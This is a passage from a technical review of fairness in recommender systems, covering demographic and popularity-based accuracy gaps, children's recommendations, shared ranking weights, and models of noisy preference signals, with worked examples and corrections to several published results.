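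Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the audit with a single matrix factorisation model, hiding 20% of each test user's items and scoring 1,000 recommendations per person. The earlier audit's age bands differed greatly in size, and some held very few people. When Neophytou and colleagues regrouped Last.fm users into bands of roughly equal size, accuracy fell steadily as age rose. Men had higher nDCG than women in both datasets, although two other accuracy scores showed no significant difference on Last.fm.

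The Last.fm records also include each listener's country. Listeners from countries with many users got more accurate lists than listeners from countries with few. Ordering the countries by GDP showed no such trend, so the amount of data from a country seems to matter more than its wealth.

### Usage as an explanation

Neophytou and colleagues then tested which user attributes best predict how well the recommender works for a person. They trained an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each attribute, so people can see how much each one matters. The attributes were age, gender, country, usage (total plays on Last.fm, number of films rated on MovieLens) and how mainstream the person's choices were. They also included the last digit of the user's ID, which should predict nothing.

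Usage ranked highest in both datasets, followed by mainstream taste and then some of the age bands. Gender ranked relatively high on MovieLens. On Last.fm, being male ranked only a little above the most "predictive" of the ten meaningless ID digits, and being female ranked below nine of them. Once the model accounted for how much people listened and to what, gender added almost no information about Last.fm users.

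Usage also differs between groups in the direction that would produce the gaps. When Neophytou and colleagues sorted Last.fm listeners into seven usage bands, 24% of those aged 34 and over fell into the lowest band and 9% into the highest, compared with 11% and 17% of those aged 18 and under. Women were somewhat more likely than men to be in the lowest band (16% against 13%) and less likely to be in the highest (11% against 16%).

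Recommendations for heavy users may score better partly because there are more hidden films to find. If an audit hides a fifth of each person's ratings, the system has 100 films to find for someone who has rated 500 and 10 for someone who has rated 50, so even a random list will tend to score better for the first person. An audit can't easily separate this effect from a real difference in how well the system predicts each person's tastes.

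A gap can still be harmful when differences in usage explain it. Neophytou and colleagues point out that people may use a service less because it serves them badly, in which case the system learns less about them and serves them even worse. Controlling for usage would then leave part of the harm out of the measurement. Their data can't show whether low usage or poor service comes first.

### Popularity and unusual tastes

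Neophytou and colleagues invented the pop-index, modelled on the h-index for scholarly impact, to measure how mainstream a person's choices are. A person's pop-index is the largest number p for which p% of the items in their history each attracted at least p% of the other users. On MovieLens, people with a higher pop-index got more accurate recommendations. On Last.fm the relationship was U-shaped, with the most accurate recommendations going to people whose tastes were either very common or very unusual.

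They suspect that the system does well for unusual listeners by recommending artists they have already played. This is hard to reconcile with the test, which scores the model on finding artists whose plays it had not seen for that person. Fans of an obscure scene may also be easy to predict because they all listen to the same few dozen artists.

A related measure concerns what the system does to people's tastes. Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, define an item's popularity as the fraction of all users who have rated it. The group average popularity, GAP, is the average popularity of the items in each person's history, averaged over the group. The same calculation on the recommendation lists gives a second GAP, and the relative change between them is

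ΔGAP = (GAP of recommendations − GAP of histories) / GAP of histories

If the films in a group's histories have an average popularity of 0.10 and its recommendations average 0.25, ΔGAP is 1.5, which means the recommended films are on average two and a half times as popular as the ones the group chose. A ΔGAP of zero means the recommendations are on average as popular as the films in the histories.

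Abdollahpouri and colleagues sorted MovieLens users by the share of popular films in their histories, counting the top 20% of films as popular. For the fifth of users with the most unusual tastes, more than half of the films they had rated were outside the top 20%. These users had the largest ΔGAP under every algorithm, even though they had rated the most films. Heavy usage therefore doesn't protect people from this problem, and an auditor who looked only at usage would expect these users to do well.

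ΔGAP is a poor measure of harm by itself. If everyone gets the same list, with an average popularity of 0.25, a group whose histories average 0.20 has a ΔGAP of 0.25, while a group whose histories average 0.10 has a ΔGAP of 1.5. The niche group tends to have the larger figure partly because its denominator is smaller. The measure also doesn't show whether people disliked the popular films they got.

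*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) summarises tests on 3,000 users each from Last.fm, MovieLens and the anime site MyAnimeList, split into thirds by how much they favour popular items. On all three sites, both algorithms tested made the largest prediction errors for the least mainstream third. The differences were small for films and anime. On MovieLens, a method that relies on similar users had an average error of 0.80 stars for the least mainstream third and 0.72 for the most mainstream.

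The genre mix of the recommendation lists also matched the least mainstream users' histories worst on all three sites. On MovieLens and MyAnimeList, these users also had the largest ΔGAP, which Kowald calls popularity lift. On MovieLens it was 0.64 for them and 0.20 for the most mainstream third. On Last.fm the order was reversed, with 0.52 for the least mainstream listeners and 0.80 for the most mainstream, although the least mainstream still had the largest errors. Kowald attributes this reversal to popularity lift counting each artist once, while people play their favourite artists repeatedly. A listener who has tried a few hundred artists but mostly plays five obscure ones will look more mainstream than they are.

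Popularity bias can explain a gap between demographic groups only if the groups differ in how mainstream their tastes are, or if the algorithms recommend popular items more heavily to one group. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) reports the second condition for gender, finding that recommenders intensified the popularity bias of female users.

### Children

Recent audits of recommendations for children give the best test of the popularity explanation, because children's tastes are more mainstream than adults' in some domains and less so in others. In *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) compared children with the dominant adult age group on films (MovieLens), music (Last.fm listening histories) and books (Book-Crossing). They defined children as users under 18, or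 under 17 for music. Children contributed 2.8% of the film ratings, 10.8% of the music plays and 2.9% of the book records. The table gives the results for iALS, a matrix factorisation model.

| | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average popularity of items in children's histories | 0.263 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Average popularity in the main adult group's histories | 0.282 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
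| nDCG for children | 0.292 | 0.038 | 0.106 |
| nDCG for the main adult group | 0.322 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| nDCG for children, trained on children's data only | 0.197 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Films and music fit the explanation well. Children chose less popular films than adults and got less accurate lists, whereas they chose more popular music and got more accurate ones. Books fit less well, since children read less popular books but scored no worse than adults (they scored higher, but the difference is not statistically significant). However, the genre mismatch between the book lists and readers' usual choices was larger for children (0.160) than for adults (0.115). So whether children seem to be served as well as adults on this dataset depends on the measure.

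Ungruh and colleagues trained a separate model for children, and accuracy fell in all three domains (last row of the table), by two thirds for books. Adults' tastes may skew the recommendations away from what children like, but the system also learns from adults' data which items go together, and the film and book data contain too few children for the system to learn this from them alone.

By contrast, Schedl and Bauer (2017) found in *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* that tailoring music recommendations to narrow age bands improved accuracy for every band up to 18 and reduced it for adults. The difference may be due to the amount of data. In the 2025 audit, the loss was smallest in music, where the children's model was trained on data from 1,878 children, compared with 218 for films and 266 for books.

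Some groups may also be harder to predict however much data there is. Ungruh and colleagues measured how far individuals' genre mixes differ from the average for their age. Among book readers, children varied most, and the variation fell with age. Among MovieLens users, the variation was lowest at 18 to 24 and increased with age after that. If tastes vary more within one group than another, equally good modelling will still leave unequal errors. Closing the gap would then mean collecting more data about the more varied group or making predictions for the other group less accurate than they could be.

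These new audits use old data. The MovieLens ratings date from around 2000, later MovieLens releases leave out demographic information, and the music plays that Ungruh and colleagues used to test recommendations are from 2009. In *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?*, Ungruh (2025) counts only 222 users under 18 in MovieLens-1M and notes that one of the most detailed music datasets is no longer publicly available. The audits also test mostly classic algorithms. They therefore can't show how large the gaps are on a current video or music app, where the models are different and children may be a much larger share of the audience.

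For children, accuracy may also be the wrong thing to equalise. A system could correctly predict that a ten-year-old will watch a violent film to the end, but the film could still be unsuitable. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026) checked whether recommendations suited children's developmental maturity, as well as whether they resembled what the children had already watched or read. It concluded that the usual ways of evaluating recommenders miss problems of this kind.

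## The view that one shared weighting of signals serves the majority

A recommender with accurate predictions can still serve some groups poorly, because a single set of signal weights for everyone tends to reflect the majority's preferences. Hsu and colleagues formalise this argument.

In their model, the utility of the recommended item to a member of group g with recorded features X, such as past jobs and clicks, is

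U(g) = E[ w*₁(g) × Y₁ + w*₂(g) × Y₂ + … | X ]

where E means the expected value, and Y₁ is 1 if the first outcome (a click, say) happens with the item shown and 0 if it doesn't. The served weights, w, don't appear in this formula. They affect users only by determining which item comes first.

The model's assumption that users value a weighted sum of the outcomes the system predicts is deliberately favourable to the system's designers. Users may also care about things that no model predicts, and Hsu and colleagues give the example of a job seeker who cares whether they agree with a company's mission. If one group cares more about such things than another, no choice of weights on clicks and applications will make up for the difference.

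### Why the true weights are the best ones to serve

A prediction is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome happens. Among all the cases where the system predicts a 30% chance of a click, 30% should end in a click. Hsu and colleagues need a slightly stronger version, in which each prediction f stays correct on average even given all the other predictions for the same item:

E[ Y_k | f₁, f₂, … ] = f_k

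Their lemma is that when predictions are calibrated in this sense, serving with weights w = c × w*, for any positive c, gives the highest possible utility. With calibrated predictions, the sum of w*_k × f_k is an item's expected utility, so ranking by that sum puts the item with the highest expected utility first. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies every score by c, which doesn't change the ranking.

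"Highest possible" here means the best use of the predictions the system has. A model that predicts a 5% chance that any user will apply for any job is calibrated if 5% of all recommendations lead to applications, but its predictions don't distinguish good jobs from bad ones, and the right weights won't fix that.

The lemma applies to one group only if the predictions are also calibrated within that group. Suppose that among users with a predicted click chance of 30%, half are women who click 40% of the time and half are men who click 20% of the time. The prediction is correct on average, but too low for the women and too high for the men. This can happen even if the features fully explain behaviour, because a model may summarise them too crudely.

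Real predictions also contain noise. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model a user choosing between two items, where the system's prediction of each behaviour has a random error. The best weight on a behaviour is then proportional to

(how much likelier the behaviour is on the item the user values more) ÷ (variance of the prediction error)

A rare but informative behaviour can therefore deserve less weight than its value alone would justify. Milli and colleagues tested this on Facebook reactions to about 70 million shared links. Weights based on value alone favoured "love" and "like", while weights that also accounted for noise favoured "love" and "wow" and produced rankings with more total value. Predictions are probably noisier for small groups, so the best weights could differ between two groups that value everything identically.

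The weights don't have to be exact. In the two-jobs example, group 0's true weight on clicks is 0.2, but any weight below 0.4 ranks the better job for that group first. A wrong weight makes users worse off only when it changes the order of the jobs, which is more likely on a site with thousands of similar vacancies than on one with two.

### Splitting the raw gap into three parts

Two groups can differ in utility because their members have different features, such as working in different industries, or because people with the same features value the results differently. Hsu and colleagues separate these by constructing a shared distribution of features, S, which gives weight to the kinds of user that are common in both groups:

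S(x) ∝ p₁(x) × p₀(x) ÷ (p₁(x) + p₀(x))

Here p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the shares of groups 1 and 0 with features x. If either share is close to zero, S(x) is too. Write E₁ for an average over group 1's features, E₀ for one over group 0's and E_S for one over the shared distribution. The raw gap is then

E₁[U(1)] − E₀[U(0)] = (E₁[U(1)] − E_S[U(1)]) + (E_S[U(1)] − E_S[U(0)]) + (E_S[U(0)] − E₀[U(0)])

Suppose there are only three kinds of user, with these invented figures:

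| | Construction | Office work | Care work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of group 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Shared distribution | 22.7% | 54.5% | 22.7% |
| Utility to a member of group 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Utility to a member of group 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average utility is 0.44 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 0, so the raw gap is 0.18. Over the shared distribution, the averages are 0.40 and 0.30. The gap therefore splits into:

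- 0.04 because group 1 has more construction workers, whom the site serves well;
- 0.10 between members of the two groups with the same features;
- 0.04 because group 0 has more care workers, whom the site serves badly.

Hsu and colleagues call the gap between people with the same features the most intuitive notion of unfairness, and say it is large when the system favours the majority's preferences. It can also be large for other reasons. In the two-jobs example, all users have the same features, so the entire raw gap of 0.24 is of this kind, but 0.14 of it would remain if each group got the job that is better for it.

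The utility gap also depends on the scale of the true weights. If group 1's weights were double group 0's, both groups would rank every item in the same order, and one set of served weights would be ideal for both. The formula would still give group 1 twice the utility. By the lemma, the scale does not affect the ranking, and the paper gives no rule for setting it.

The assumption that people with the same features behave alike is more plausible when the features are detailed. But as the features become more detailed, fewer members of the two groups match, so the comparison is based on fewer and less typical people.

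### The bound on the gap between matched users

Hsu and colleagues then put an upper limit on the difference between people with the same features. For the item shown, that difference is the average over the shared distribution of the sum, over outcomes, of

(w*_k(1) − w*_k(0)) × Y_k

To get the bound, replace Y_k with f_k + (Y_k − f_k), the prediction plus its error. Then add and subtract the served weight w_k in the part that multiplies the prediction:

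(w*_k(1) − w*_k(0)) × (Y_k − f_k) + (w*_k(1) − w_k) × f_k + (w_k − w*_k(0)) × f_k

By the triangle inequality, a sum is never larger than the sum of its absolute values, so the gap is at most the average of

|w*_k(1) − w*_k(0)| × |Y_k − f_k| + |w_k − w*_k(0)| × f_k + |w_k − w*_k(1)| × f_k

added up over all outcomes. The term with Y_k − f_k comes from prediction error, which differences in preference magnify. The other two come from the distance between the served weights and each group's true weights. Hsu and colleagues conclude that accurate models matter but that mismatched weights are a separate source of gaps, which most research on fairness has ignored.

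The conclusion is reasonable, but the bound gives it little support. If group 1 weights an outcome at 0.8 and group 0 weights it at 0.2, a served weight of 0.5 is 0.3 away from each, for a total of 0.6. A served weight of 0.68 is 0.12 from group 1's weight and 0.48 from group 0's, which also totals 0.6. The total is the same for a served weight of 0.8, which matches group 1 exactly. For a fixed item, any served weight between the two groups' true weights gives the same bound, whether the system is a fair compromise or built entirely for the majority.

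This happens because the served weight w does not appear in the quantity being bounded. Hsu and colleagues introduced it by adding and subtracting it, and it would cancel without the absolute values. Changing w can change the real gap only by changing which item is recommended, and the bound has no term for that.

The bound is also loose. In the two-jobs example, the true gap is 0.24, but the bound is 0.768. The two terms for mismatched weights contribute 0.36. The error term adds 0.408 even though every predicted probability is exact, because a click with a probability of 0.5 either happens or doesn't, so the prediction always differs from the outcome by 0.5. In the appendix, Hsu and colleagues stop a step earlier and keep the signs of the errors, which then average out, and that version gives 0.36.

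A bound on the shortfall would suit the argument better, and it takes one step to derive. Leave retrieval aside and assume exact predictions. Let f_k be the predictions for the item shown and f′_k those for the item that group g would value most. The system ranked the item shown first, so the sum of w_k × (f′_k − f_k) can't be positive, and subtracting it from the shortfall can't make the shortfall smaller:

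shortfall of g = sum of w*_k(g) × (f′_k − f_k) ≤ sum of (w*_k(g) − w_k) × (f′_k − f_k)

For group 0 in the example, the limit is 0.24 and the actual shortfall is 0.10. Unlike the published bound, this limit shrinks to zero as the served weights w approach the group's own. It shows the conflict between the groups directly, because moving w towards one group's true weights generally moves it away from the other's.

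### Items that never reach the ranking

The weights can only rank the items that retrieval supplies. Retrieval models are usually built to find items that score well on a single outcome, often clicks, and Hsu and colleagues point out that a separate team may run them, concerned mainly with speed and memory. Suppose the job site retrieves only the job most likely to be clicked. It drops job B, so group 0 gets job A and a shortfall of 0.10 even if the last stage uses group 0's own weights.

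Hsu and colleagues measure retrieval quality by the best item retrieved, where an item's worth is the number of outcomes it leads to (a click and an application count as two). Their theorem concerns the part of the gap that comes from features common only in group 1. If retrieval quality for group 1's typical users exceeds that for the shared distribution by more than ε, this part of the gap is at least ε times the smallest of group 1's true weights, however good the later models and weights are.

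The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is a group whose true weights are 0.2 on clicks and 0.8 on applications. Retrieval returns only job A for the group's typical users and only job B for users with features that both groups share. Job A leads to an average of 0.6 outcomes (0.5 clicks and 0.1 applications) and job B to 0.5 (0.2 clicks and 0.3 applications), so the typical users get better retrieval by this measure. The theorem implies that they should be better off by about 0.02, but their utility is 0.18, while the other users get 0.28.

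The error comes from counting all outcomes equally when the group values some more than others. The published proof also derives an upper limit on utility for each set of users, then subtracts one limit from the other as if users actually reached both. If the measure of retrieval quality instead used the group's own weights and each item's expected outcomes, the difference in quality would equal the difference in utility under perfect later stages.

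The main point still holds after the repair, so changing the weights at the last stage, where they are easiest to change, won't fix the problem. Copying the right weights into the earlier stages may not be enough either. *UniRec* tests many weights in the stage before a final ranking formula that puts 1.5 on clicks, 2 on likes and 3 on long views. Over 10,000 requests, the weights that best reproduced the final order differed from those in the formula. The earlier stage works with different candidates and less accurate predictions, so the same formula orders items differently there.

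### Learned rankings can still share weights

Some platforms no longer set ranking weights by hand, which might seem to make the argument out of date. *Pantheon* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, replaced its formula for ranking live streams with a neural network that takes each user's features into account. The service has 400 million daily users, and the change increased the number who clicked on a stream by more than 1%.

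The network still learns from a shared weighting. During training, Cao and colleagues compare its single score with each recorded outcome, such as a click or a long view, and add up the errors using one set of weights for all users. An automated search finds those weights, but they don't vary between people. The error measure is cross-entropy, the standard one for yes-or-no outcomes, and the score that minimises a weighted sum of cross-entropies is the weighted average of the outcomes' true probabilities:

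best score = (w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

With weights of 0.68 and 0.32, a perfectly trained network would give job A a score of 0.372 for every user in the two-jobs example, as the hand-made formula did. Personalising the network improves its estimates of what each user will do but doesn't change the weight given to each action.

Hand-set weights also remain in use. *ReAlign* (2026), a method for reordering lists, sums its predicted outcomes using importance weights that people set for the product. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) instead trains a personalised model to combine the predictions, but its training labels are logged behaviour too.

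The best experimental evidence against using one setting for everyone comes from notification limits, a different part of a recommender. LinkedIn used to apply the same daily cap on notifications to every member. Tu, Basu and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity*, assigned different caps at random for two weeks, used the results to find cohorts of members who responded differently, and gave each cohort its own cap. In a live test, the cohort caps raised visits by 1.39% compared with the shared cap and made no significant difference to how many people turned notifications off. Tu and colleagues argue that a single setting can leave under-represented groups worse off because the majority dominates the average effect.

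The experiment shows that responses differ enough to matter, but it didn't test whether minorities lose out. It grouped members using data such as their activity and networks, and the results aren't broken down by gender, age or ethnicity. It also measured success by visits to LinkedIn, which benefit the company whether or not they benefit the member.

### How anyone could learn a group's true weights

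The two-jobs example showed the main obstacle. Hsu and colleagues assume that people with the same features behave alike, so swapping the two groups' true weights would leave the click and application logs unchanged, no matter how many users the site has.

If, instead, people who care more about applying also apply more often, the logs would be informative about that preference. But predictions that ignore group would generally be too low for one group and too high for the other, so the problem would become one of unequal accuracy. The logs can't reveal the case distinctive to this view, in which every model is right for every group and only the weights are wrong.

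Behaviour differs between groups. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a study in which older users' click rate was more than three times that of younger users. But the study compared whole age groups, so it doesn't show that people with the same features behave differently. Inferring true weights from such differences also requires assumptions about what each action means. Maghakian and colleagues note an earlier proof that, without such assumptions, no method can learn satisfaction from feedback alone. Their own method assumes that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content. They tested it on simulated readers of five news outlets, not on demographic groups.

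A job site could go beyond its logs by measuring an outcome closer to what people want, such as being hired. It could assign different weights at random and find which set leads to the most hires in each group. If hires were a good measure of utility, then by the lemma those weights should approximate w*(g). But if employers reject one group's applications more often, the experiment will lead to a lower weight on applications for that group, even if its members want the jobs just as much.

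Hires are also rare. A standard test needs roughly 160,000 members of the group for each set of weights to detect a rise in the hire rate from 1% to 1.1%. If the group makes up 20% of users, the test needs about 800,000 users per set.

Surveys are more direct, since a platform can ask people whether they valued an item and check which of their actions go with a yes. Milli and colleagues describe this procedure for all users pooled together and note that a platform could personalise it. Doing it for each group would need many more answers, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) estimates that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than observing behaviour. Platforms do run surveys, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several found a link between predicted survey answers and how long users stayed with the service,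 though it identifies no clear public evidence of this.

No published study seems to have measured w*(g) for real demographic groups. Hsu and colleagues invented the groups' preferences for their experiments, and they shuffled the gender labels in the film data to remove any real difference in behaviour. Facebook has measured the value of interactions, but a leaked document that Milli and colleagues quote describes their value to the person who posted the content, not the person who saw it.

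The Facebook data that Milli and colleagues used come closest. They contain counts of each reaction by age, gender and political leaning, but the researchers combined the groups and estimated one set of weights. They treated a "love" reaction as a sign that the user valued the link and scored the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. Anyone with access to the data could repeat the calculation for each group, but the results would be comparable only if "love" meant the same thing to every group. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) has the same difficulty because it used clicks on "See less often" as its reference point when estimating the value of retweets, replies and clicks on Twitter.

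## The view that behavioural signals measure some groups' preferences less well

Choosing the right weights for a group requires knowing what its members want, and clicks, viewing time and applications are imperfect evidence of this. On the fourth view, utility gaps come from flaws in this evidence. Sometimes the platform tries to serve users well but misjudges what they want because the signals are noisy, and sometimes it tries to increase the signals themselves, which only roughly match what users value.

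### Why noise favours the majority

In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt uses a simple model of noisy preference measurement, with two items and two types of user. A fraction p of users belong to the minority type and like only one item, and everyone else likes only the other. The preferred item is worth 1 to a user and the other is worth 0, so a type's average utility is the share of its members who get their preferred item. The system receives one noisy signal about each user and picks the item with the higher expected utility. It earns nothing from clicks or sales, so any utility gap between the types comes from measurement error alone.

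By Bayes' rule, the chance that a user with signal s belongs to the minority is

P(minority | s) = p × f₀(s) ÷ (p × f₀(s) + (1 − p) × f₁(s))

where f₀(s) and f₁(s) are how likely minority and majority users are to produce that signal. The minority's item is the better guess only when this chance is above one half, which means

f₀(s) ÷ f₁(s) > (1 − p) ÷ p

With p = 0.2, the right-hand side is 4. If a signal is twice as likely for a minority user as for a majority user, the chance that the user belongs to the minority is only one in three, so the system does best to recommend the majority's item. This likelihood ratio is well above 4 for a clear signal but often below 4 for a noisy one.

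Now suppose the signals are normally distributed, around 0 for minority users and around 1 for majority users, with the same standard deviation k. The ratio f₀(s) ÷ f₁(s) is then e raised to the power (1 − 2s) ÷ 2k². Taking logarithms, the system should recommend the minority's item whenever the signal is below the cut-off

c = 1/2 + k² × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Because p is less than one half, the logarithm is negative, and more noise moves the cut-off further to the minority's side. Minority users get utility Φ(c ÷ k) and majority users get Φ((1 − c) ÷ k), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With p = 0.2:

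| Noise, k | Cut-off, c | Minority utility | Majority utility | Users who get the minority's item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 16.0% |
| 1 | −0.89 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 6.1% |

At k = 1, the cut-off lies beyond the minority's average signal of 0, so even a typical minority user gets the wrong item. The majority loses a little at moderate noise but recovers at high noise, because the system then has almost no information about anyone and recommends the majority's item to everyone.

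This is the best that a system maximising average utility can do. Putting the cut-off halfway between the types at k = 1 would give both types 0.69, but it would lower the average from 0.81 to 0.69. Recommending the majority's item to everyone would give an average of 0.80, so at this noise level personalisation has lost nearly all its benefit.

(The figures in the table differ from those that Haupt's own utility formulas would give. The paper derives the cut-off correctly but then halves the logarithmic term, which would put the minority at 0.42 instead of 0.19 at k = 1. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that noise hurts the minority. With the term restored, the share of users who get the minority's item falls at every noise level, whereas Haupt proves this only when noise is not too large.)

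### When the noise is symmetric, and when it isn't

Both types had equally noisy signals in that example. Haupt calls the general condition symmetric noise. It holds when signals can be paired so that minority users produce one signal in each pair exactly as often as majority users produce the other. In the normal case, 0.2 pairs with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.7. The condition allows any amount of noise.

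Haupt's main theorem is that under symmetric noise the system never recommends the minority's item to more than a fraction p of users, where p is the minority's share of users. This holds for normal noise but not in general. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of users and the system classifies 85% of each type correctly. Then 17% of all users are minority members classified correctly and 12% are majority members misclassified, so 29% look like minority members. Most of that 29% do belong to the minority, so the system should recommend the minority's item to all of them, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 20%. The published proof takes an inequality that holds for signals leading to the minority's item and wrongly applies it to their partner signals, which lead to the majority's item. The correct limit is 2p(1 − p), or 32% here.

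The weaker claim that the minority is never better off than the majority still holds under symmetric noise, and this is the claim that matters for utility gaps. If a signal leads the system to recommend the minority's item, its partner must lead the system to recommend the majority's. Majority users produce those partners exactly as often as minority users produce the originals, so the majority gets its own item at least as often as the minority does.

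Asymmetric noise, where the system identifies one type more accurately than the other, can reverse the order. The table shows its effect, still with p = 0.2.

| Minority users read correctly | Majority users read correctly | Minority utility | Majority utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 1 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 76% | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 74% | 0 | 1 |

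In the fourth row, all minority users give the minority signal, but so do 24% of majority users. Minority users slightly outnumber majority users among those with this signal (20% of the population against 19.2%), so everyone with it gets the minority's item. This is close to the largest share possible. Haupt shows that, however noisy the signals are, the system recommends the minority's item to at most 2p of users (40% here), because the majority users who get that item can't outnumber the minority users who do. The majority's utility therefore can't fall below (1 − 2p) ÷ (1 − p), which is 0.75 here, but the minority's utility has no such lower bound.

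The last row shows how fragile the fourth row's result is. When two more majority users in every hundred look like minority members, the system ignores the signal and the minority's utility drops from 1 to 0, even though the minority's own signals haven't changed. So it isn't enough to measure how accurately a system identifies minority users, because they can lose all their utility when it misidentifies too many majority users. Real systems have many items and many signals, so the losses would be less abrupt.

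Haupt's types are defined by what people like, so a demographic gap appears only if the types are spread unevenly across groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, 30% of women and 10% of men belong to the minority type, and k = 0.5. Women's average utility is then 0.85 and men's is 0.92. This gap of 0.07 is much smaller than the 0.33 gap between the types, so an audit by gender would miss most of the harm.

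### Users who work to be understood

The noise might be asymmetric partly because some users try to correct it. In a survey of TikTok users reported in *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (Haupt, 2025), participants described making such efforts. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports, from a large online survey, that people choose content partly to influence what they are recommended later. Users with unusual tastes have more to gain from this than users whom the default already suits.

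If minority users end up with the right items this way, a comparison of recommendations would show no gap. But they would have spent time searching, hiding posts and liking things on purpose to get those items, and Haupt's measure of utility doesn't count that time.

The same behaviour can also make signals harder to read. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a lab experiment in which nearly half of participants said they acted strategically, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it. Two people might enjoy a cat video equally but not want a feed full of cats. One believes that the platform tracks viewing time and scrolls past. The other believes that only likes count, so she watches to the end without pressing the button. A system trained on viewing time will then estimate different tastes for them. If such beliefs vary with age or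 education, the reliability of the signal will vary too, but neither this experiment nor the survey shows that they do.

### Platforms that maximise the signal

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that aims for engagement instead of utility. On each visit it shows the user two items, each either popular or niche. The user picks one of them or leaves, whichever is worth most at that moment. Each option's worth is a base value plus random variation. Leaving has a base value of 0, and popular items have the same positive base value, V, for everyone. Niche items have a base value of (1 − p) ÷ p for a fraction p of users and −1 for everyone else, so their average base value is zero. The platform can see what users pick but not how much they value it.

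If the two items have base values V₁ and V₂, the standard formulas for this kind of choice are

chance of picking an item = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) ÷ (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

expected utility = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

If V = 1 and p = 0.2, niche items are worth 4 to their fans. With two popular items on offer, a fan picks something on 84% of visits and gets an expected utility of 1.86. With two niche items, the fan picks something on 99% of visits and gets 4.70. Utility is two and a half times as high, but engagement is only about a sixth higher, because a visit can't produce more than one pick.

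Finding the fans lowers engagement, since it means showing niche items to people who mostly dislike them. Besbes and colleagues prove that if p is small enough, showing everyone two popular items for ever maximises engagement. The platform then never discovers who the fans are, and it cannot tell from its data that it is missing them.

Their remedy, PEAR, first shows each user one popular and one niche item. After each visit it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is a fan, and once that probability falls below a threshold p, it shows two popular items instead. With V = 1, people who aren't fans pick the niche item only 9% of the time, so for most of them the experiment lasts a single visit. The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items. The discount factor, δ, is how much the platform values the next visit relative to this one.

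| Discount factor, δ | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform therefore gives up almost no engagement for a large gain in utility. However, the size of that gain depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The percentages apply in the limit as p approaches zero, and the fewer fans there are, the more each one is assumed to care. At p = 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to a fan, while a popular item is worth 1. Under PEAR, almost all users do slightly worse and a tiny group does far better, so the 50% rise in average utility is meaningful only if it makes sense to add their utilities together.

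With a larger minority, the conflict between engagement and utility can disappear. Besbes and colleagues also test a simpler rule, DICE, which doesn't require knowing how values are distributed. It shows one item of each kind for a fixed number of visits, then shows only the kind that the user picked more often. With p = 0.2, V = 1 and δ = 0.99, showing both kinds for five visits and then specialising would raise total engagement by about 2% over showing only popular items. Neglecting a minority of that size would be a commercial mistake as well as bad for those users. In Besbes and colleagues' own simulations of DICE, engagement and utility conflict mainly when few users like niche items.

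*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) addresses a problem like the population imbalance that Yao and Huang simulated, where honest ratings lead to poor predictions for people with rarer tastes. It proposes that majority users rate the minority's items more highly than they think the items deserve, and gives conditions under which this makes nobody worse off. It is hard to see who would organise this, but a platform could get much of the same effect by giving the minority's ratings more weight in training.

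### What happened when Netflix improved its inference

These models predict that better inference will spread recommendations beyond the most popular items. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released.

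The improved system recommended fewer titles from the most popular 5% and more of medium popularity. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, whereas adding variety for its own sake would probably have reduced it.

That fits the idea that a recommender falls back on popular items when its evidence is weak, although the improvements also changed how much weight different user actions had in training. Titles in the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, so subscribers with the rarest tastes may not have benefited. Aridor and colleagues didn't break down the results by demographic group. It is also unclear whether subscribers enjoyed their viewing more, because they gave more thumbs-up in total but to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played.

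### Does the reliability of signals differ between groups?

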